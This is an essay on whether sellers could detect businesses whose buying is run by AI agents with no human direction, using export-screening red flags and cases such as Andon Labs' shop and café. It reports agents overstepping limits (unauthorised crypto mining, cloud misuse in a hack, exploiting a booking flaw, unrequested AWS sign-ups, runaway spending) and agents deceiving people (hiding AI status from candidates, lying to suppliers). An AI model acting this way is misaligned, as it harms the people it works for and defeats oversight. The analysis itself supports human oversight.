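Suppose the founder of the coffee company hands its purchasing to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. At first the founder sets budgets and reads a weekly report. A year later the founder has stopped reading the reports, and nobody has taken over. The company is still registered and customers still pay it, so the agents keep ordering beans, renting servers and signing up for services. The company has become an AI-run buyer, an organisation whose purchases AI systems choose and place without effective human direction.

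Direction is effective if a person decides what the buying is for, knows roughly what the company buys and can stop the purchases. A factory whose software reorders bearings when stocks run low passes this test easily. Requiring a person to approve every purchase would be too strict. EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* describes payments between agents that Mastercard intends for frequent, very small transactions, which no person could approve one by one.

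When a criminal uses AI to write convincing e-mails to pump makers, a person directs the buying and intends a forbidden use, so the catch-all rules and the usual red flags apply. The neglected coffee company is a different problem because there may be no forbidden use and no culprit.

No public report appears to describe a company that has lost all human direction, but several trials come close enough to show what a seller would see.

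### What AI buyers have done so far

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in its office. Anthropic found that Claudius was good at identifying suppliers of unusual goods but made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better software, in which Claudius reliably found goods and set prices that left a profit. Anthropic still gave it no means of payment, so it always had to check with a human before buying, and suppliers were filling orders that a person had approved.

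Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up that built the shop with Anthropic, has since given agents more freedom. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city and handed the business to an agent called Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna was in charge of hiring, stock, prices and dealings with vendors. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without a human, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of how often people stepped in, but the orders it lists, for tinned seafood and greeting cards, are ones any gift shop might place.

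In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm where an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, manages the business and human baristas make the coffee. Daily Sabah reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the office vending machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". He has an interest in saying so, and the café had a harder start. It made more than $5,700 in sales in its early weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, with much of the money spent on one-time costs. A company that loses money stops buying when its account is empty, so the AI-run buyers that last will be those that earn a profit or start with a great deal of cash.

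All these businesses have people behind them, so they are not AI-run buyers in the strict sense. Andon Labs holds the lease in San Francisco, and the café's website names a registered company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. But a wholesaler who received Mona's orders would have had trouble telling them from an AI-run buyer's orders.

### Purchases that nobody approved

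Agents have also bought computing power that their users did not want. In May 2026 someone set an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, with no spending limit and no human approval. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

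*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports a smaller case. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested.

In both cases AWS had a real customer with a valid account. The DN42 agent spent roughly 20,000 times as much per day as the job required. AWS could not have known what the job required, but it could see a sudden rise in spending. An alert to the account's owner would have been useful whether the cause was an agent, a thief or a typing error. Both owners eventually noticed and objected, but at a company without human direction, nobody would read the alert.

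Other agents have obtained services without buying them. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training mined cryptocurrency on its developers' chips without being asked, and that a cloud provider's firewall first detected the activity. OpenAI models that hacked another company in July 2026 also used a cloud customer's computing environment without permission, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system. Customer screening cannot catch such agents because they never become customers, so providers have to rely on security monitoring.

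### Which red flags would appear

The table applies the groups of BIS red flags to a company like the neglected coffee company, which is unusual only in that nobody directs it.

| Group of red flags | Would they appear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and activities | Sometimes | The company keeps its old record, but its owner may be hard to identify or reach |
| Fit between product and business | Sometimes | Agents make odd purchases by mistake |
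| Conduct during the sale | Rarely | Agents can answer technical questions and produce consistent papers |
| Logistics and destination | Rarely | The company has no reason to disguise where goods are going |
| Links to listed parties | Only by coincidence | Losing human direction does not connect a company with a listed one |
| The item's status or history | Rarely | These flags mostly concern altered, unlicensed or especially sensitive items |

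A front company usually has no history, but a company that lost human direction last month may have ten years of accounts and a good payment record. An identity check when it opened its account would have found a founder who really was in charge, so the seller won't learn of the change unless it checks again.

Ownership and contact details are more revealing. The Stockholm café's website lists Mona's e-mail address as the contact. A wholesaler could look up Vectorview AB and ask to speak to a director. If every such request came back to the agent, the wholesaler would have good reason for concern. None of the 29 red flags that BIS publishes covers this. The closest is a customer's reluctance to discuss the end use, but an agent may discuss it at length.

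Orders that don't fit the buyer's business could alert a seller. Mona, an AI buying for a tiny café, ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. According to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026), it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that need fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

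Most of these orders would have looked normal to a wholesaler, because cafés do use eggs, napkins and tomatoes. Only somebody who knew the kitchen could see the mistake. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so Mona loses track of earlier orders.

Better memory should make clumsy orders rarer, so a seller that learned to look for them would catch today's agents but miss later ones. The mismatches that export screening looks for are more lasting evidence, because they come from what the real user needs.

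**Conduct.** A purchasing agent who knows nothing about pumps raises a red flag. An AI agent can read the manual, discuss water vapour and power supplies, and keep its answers consistent with the end-use statement, but consistent paperwork can still be wrong. When the AI agent Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit, it attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Questions that require someone to look at the site are therefore harder for an agent than questions about the product. They aren't conclusive, because an employee could take a photograph or measurement on the agent's instructions.

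The permit application got as far as it did partly because the police website did not require BankID, a Swedish electronic ID that belongs to an individual. If a service requires this kind of ID, a person has to take part at least once.

Sellers cannot reliably identify an AI buyer by asking whether it is one. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' account, reports that Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Daily Sabah reports that the agent in an earlier vending-machine trial gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices to gain leverage. A seller should give an agent's assurance about its own supervision no more weight than a suspect buyer's signed statement.

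Refusing a site visit would be as suspicious in an AI-run buyer as in any other, but the company has no particular reason to refuse. A visitor to the Stockholm café would find baristas serving customers, and the baristas could confirm that the café uses the bread it orders. They take their instructions from Mona, the AI agent, so their presence does not show that a human directs the buying. To check that, the visitor would have to ask who can overrule Mona and then speak to that person.

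### What payment schemes identify

Card companies have begun to identify buying agents, because a shop needs to know whether the program at its online checkout has permission to pay. Under Visa's scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets an agent and then issues it a unique key, which the agent uses to sign its messages to a shop, according to VentureBeat. Visa says each message indicates that Visa trusts the agent and that the agent intends to look up or buy a particular product, and includes data that help the shop recognise the consumer. Visa's *Security and Trust* calls the vetting "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

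Other companies are trying to make such schemes work together. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the payments company Ant International is developing a shared framework with Visa and Mastercard. Adams's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (2026) reports that Rain, a digital-currency technology company, has joined with about two dozen companies to standardise how agents are authorised to spend. Sellers will probably still have to deal with several standards. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win.

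The card networks are also moving from consumer to business payments. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what AI agents may do.

These schemes would help a seller identify which agent is buying and whose account it is using, so the seller would have someone to contact. They would be much less useful for checking whether that person is still paying attention. If the coffee company's founder stopped reading the agent's reports, the agent would still have its key and its signatures would still be valid.

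The card networks could address this by making permission to spend expire unless the responsible person renews it, say every 90 days. An unsupervised agent would then lose the ability to pay, even if no seller noticed it. But if a founder missed a renewal because of illness or a holiday, the company could be unable to buy anything.

### One correct flag in 10,000

Suppose a provider of computing power has 1,000,000 business accounts. Of these, 300,000 buy through AI agents, and 30 of those no longer have a human directing them. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the provider flags every account that buys through an agent, it catches all 30, but only one flag in 10,000 is correct. Picking accounts at random would find one in about 33,000, so flagging is only about three times better than chance. At two hours per review, checking all the flags would take 300 people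 a full year.

A second test should check whether a person is directing the purchases. The provider could ask each of these accounts to name a responsible person and then contact that person periodically. That person would explain what the company had recently bought and why, then pause and restart the agents' buying. The pause is the most useful part because a director who signs whatever arrives can still confirm that all is well, whereas being unable to stop the buying would show that the person does not direct it.

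Suppose the check takes ten minutes of staff time. Suppose also that 1 per cent of properly directed accounts fail it, because the named person has changed jobs or ignored the message, and that 80 per cent of accounts without direction fail it.

| Accounts the provider checks | Staff hours per round | Accounts that fail | Of these, without direction | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent buyer | 50,000 | 3,024 | 24 | 1 in 126 |
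| Agent buyers with no human login for 90 days | 5,000 | 322 | 22 | 1 in 15 |
| The 6,000 largest agent buyers | 1,000 | 72 | 12 | 1 in 6 |

The second row assumes that 10 per cent of the directed accounts and 27 of the 30 undirected accounts have had no human login for 90 days. The last row assumes that 15 of the 30 undirected accounts are among the largest accounts.

Looking at logins first cuts the work by nine-tenths and misses only about two of the companies. The table makes this method look better than it is, though, because people who seldom log in probably also ignore messages. If 5 per cent of these people failed the check instead of 1 per cent, only about one flag in 70 would be correct.

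Checking only the largest accounts misses 18 of the 30 companies. It is still the most sensible place to start, because each round takes only half a full-time job and a company that rents little computing power can do less harm.

The provider also has to decide how often to check. With yearly checks, a company that lost direction would go unnoticed for six months on average, even if it failed the first check afterward. Quarterly checks would cut this to about six weeks but cost four times as much.

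Even in the best case, 60 of the 72 accounts that fail belong to honest customers, and some may host a clinic's records or a town's website. The provider should therefore stop a failed account from buying more computing power before it considers switching off what the account already uses.

The named-person check and the expiring permission are inferences from export screening and from how the payment keys work. No regulator or card network appears to have proposed either as a way to find AI-run buyers. Published proposals have had other aims. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for vetting the largest cloud customers, for example, was not limited to those that use agents. Willison, a software developer, argues that people who run experiments like the café should keep a human involved in any outgoing action that affects others. Mona, for instance, often sent suppliers several e-mails headed "EMERGENCY"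 to correct its own mistakes. His proposal would work well where an operator accepts that duty, but a check by the seller is meant for companies that no longer have a person to accept it.

### What each kind of seller can see

A pump maker, a cloud provider and an accountant would each see a different part of the coffee company.

| What it sells | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
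| Computing power | Spending, activity and logins, hour by hour | What the work is for |
| Physical equipment | The exact specification, the delivery address and sometimes the site | What happens after delivery |
| Professional services | Who gives instructions, signs the accounts and owns the company | What the agents buy elsewhere |
| The AI agent itself, as an online service | Instructions and approvals from people, or their absence | Purchases through other agents |

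Cloud providers see the most activity, but they sell much of their service without any conversation. The DN42 agent could rent five large servers within moments, while a pump maker would first have to open an e-mail.

Equipment makers get fewer chances to notice that a buyer is run by AI, but their chances are better because someone has to unload, connect and sign for an order of 40 pumps. Anthropic's agents also needed people to deliver goods and fill the shelves. A technician installing the pumps can ask employees whom to call if something goes wrong, and can notice if they all name the agent.

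Accountants and lawyers come closest to asking who directs the company, because they normally have to establish who owns it and who may instruct them. Somebody must also approve the annual accounts. Confidentiality duties may prevent them from reporting a client, but they can usually stop acting for it. Other service providers would learn much less. For example, Luna commissioned a mural for its shop, and a painter has little reason to ask who manages a customer's business.

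A company that supplies AI agents as an online service may be best placed to notice a buyer run by AI, because it could tell that an agent had placed 500 orders since a human last instructed it, without knowing what the orders were for. This does not work if the coffee company runs a freely downloadable model on its own or rented servers, because no such supplier is involved. Business customers would object to a supplier reading their instructions, but recording only when a person last gave one is far less intrusive.

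### Gaps in the law and between agencies

Catch-all controls depend on a forbidden use, user or destination. A coffee company that has nobody in charge and rents servers fits none of the headings in part 744 of the US rules. Section 744.24 depends on where the user of the computing power has its headquarters, whether or not a person is in charge there. The rental also falls outside the weapons and military uses in Article 4 of the EU regulation. If the company and the provider are both American and the servers stay in the United States, there is usually no export to control.

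Existing rules would still apply if an AI-run buyer ordered something dangerous. A manufacturer that received an order for pumps to handle uranium hexafluoride would have to inquire, whether a person or an AI had sent it. The European test is awkward to apply because it depends on whether the exporter is aware that the goods are "intended" for a weapons programme, and possibly nobody at the buying company intended anything. The American test is easier to adapt because it depends on what the seller knows about the end use.

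A seller with only a general suspicion has no suitable agency to call. BIS has a phone line for exporters who are unsure whether they have seen a red flag, but its staff look for violations of export rules. HSI and the FBI investigate crimes, and having an inattentive founder is not obviously a crime. Company registries list directors but do not show whether those directors make decisions.

OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records one such case. The entry is marked as AI-generated and as not being the organisation's official view. It concerns labour rights and does not deal with purchasing. A monitor like this can show how common a problem is, but it cannot force a company to name a responsible human.

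Responsibility is also unclear when something goes wrong. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. In the café's case, people could at least turn to Vectorview AB. If a company without human direction owed a supplier money, the supplier could sue it like any other debtor, but might find nobody to negotiate with.

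The seller may also use software instead of a person to read customer messages. BIS's guidance assumes that an employee will notice a red flag and does not address cases where only a program has read the message, though BIS could clarify this in one sentence. Since the duty to inquire covers information that "comes to your firm", a seller would be unwise to assume that automating its inbox removes the duty.

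When AI agents act for both buyer and seller, they can complete a sale that neither would question. In Project Deal, a trial in which Anthropic had Claude agents trade goods for its staff, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had allowed it to buy a gift for itself. The selling agent replied enthusiastically. The purchase was harmless, and a human had set a $5 limit, but an agent buying for itself is the kind of end use that should prompt a question.

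A second AI system is also a weak supervisor, at least if it resembles the first. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a "chief executive" agent supervise Claudius, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. A seller that wants to know whether a human is in charge should therefore have a person check.

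### For and against relying on sellers

An AI system can do little in the world without suppliers. It needs servers to run on, and a business it runs needs electricity, an internet connection and, in Mona's case, bread. The companies that supply these things already hold records of orders and payments, so they could look for a missing human without any new surveillance. They can also act on what they find by refusing the next order. This argument is strongest for computing power, because relatively few companies provide it in large quantities and an agent that loses its servers stops unless it has others. A provider could learn from a simple search of its own records that an account's owner had not logged in for three months, which no government office would notice.

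Sellers would struggle to notice that an AI runs a buyer, because this leaves almost no trace in a transaction. Export screening is easier because weapons programmes need unusual goods. An AI-run company needs the same servers, software and everyday supplies as other companies, and every sign of it is also common among honest customers. The seller also gains nothing by looking. If it cuts off a profitable account, it loses the income, and the customer can move to a less careful competitor, as refused pump buyers do. Authorities already have trouble getting nuclear suppliers to report their customers, and a vague duty to look out for absent managers would probably lead sellers to report nothing or to send in many useless reports.

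For most sellers the objections hold. A napkin wholesaler has little chance of identifying an AI-run café and could do little about it. The objections are weaker for a provider that rents hundreds of advanced chips to one customer, because it has few accounts, already talks to the customer, and could make a ten-minute call that costs almost nothing compared with the contract. The provider would also be checking who will answer if the bill is wrong, which it has a commercial reason to know.
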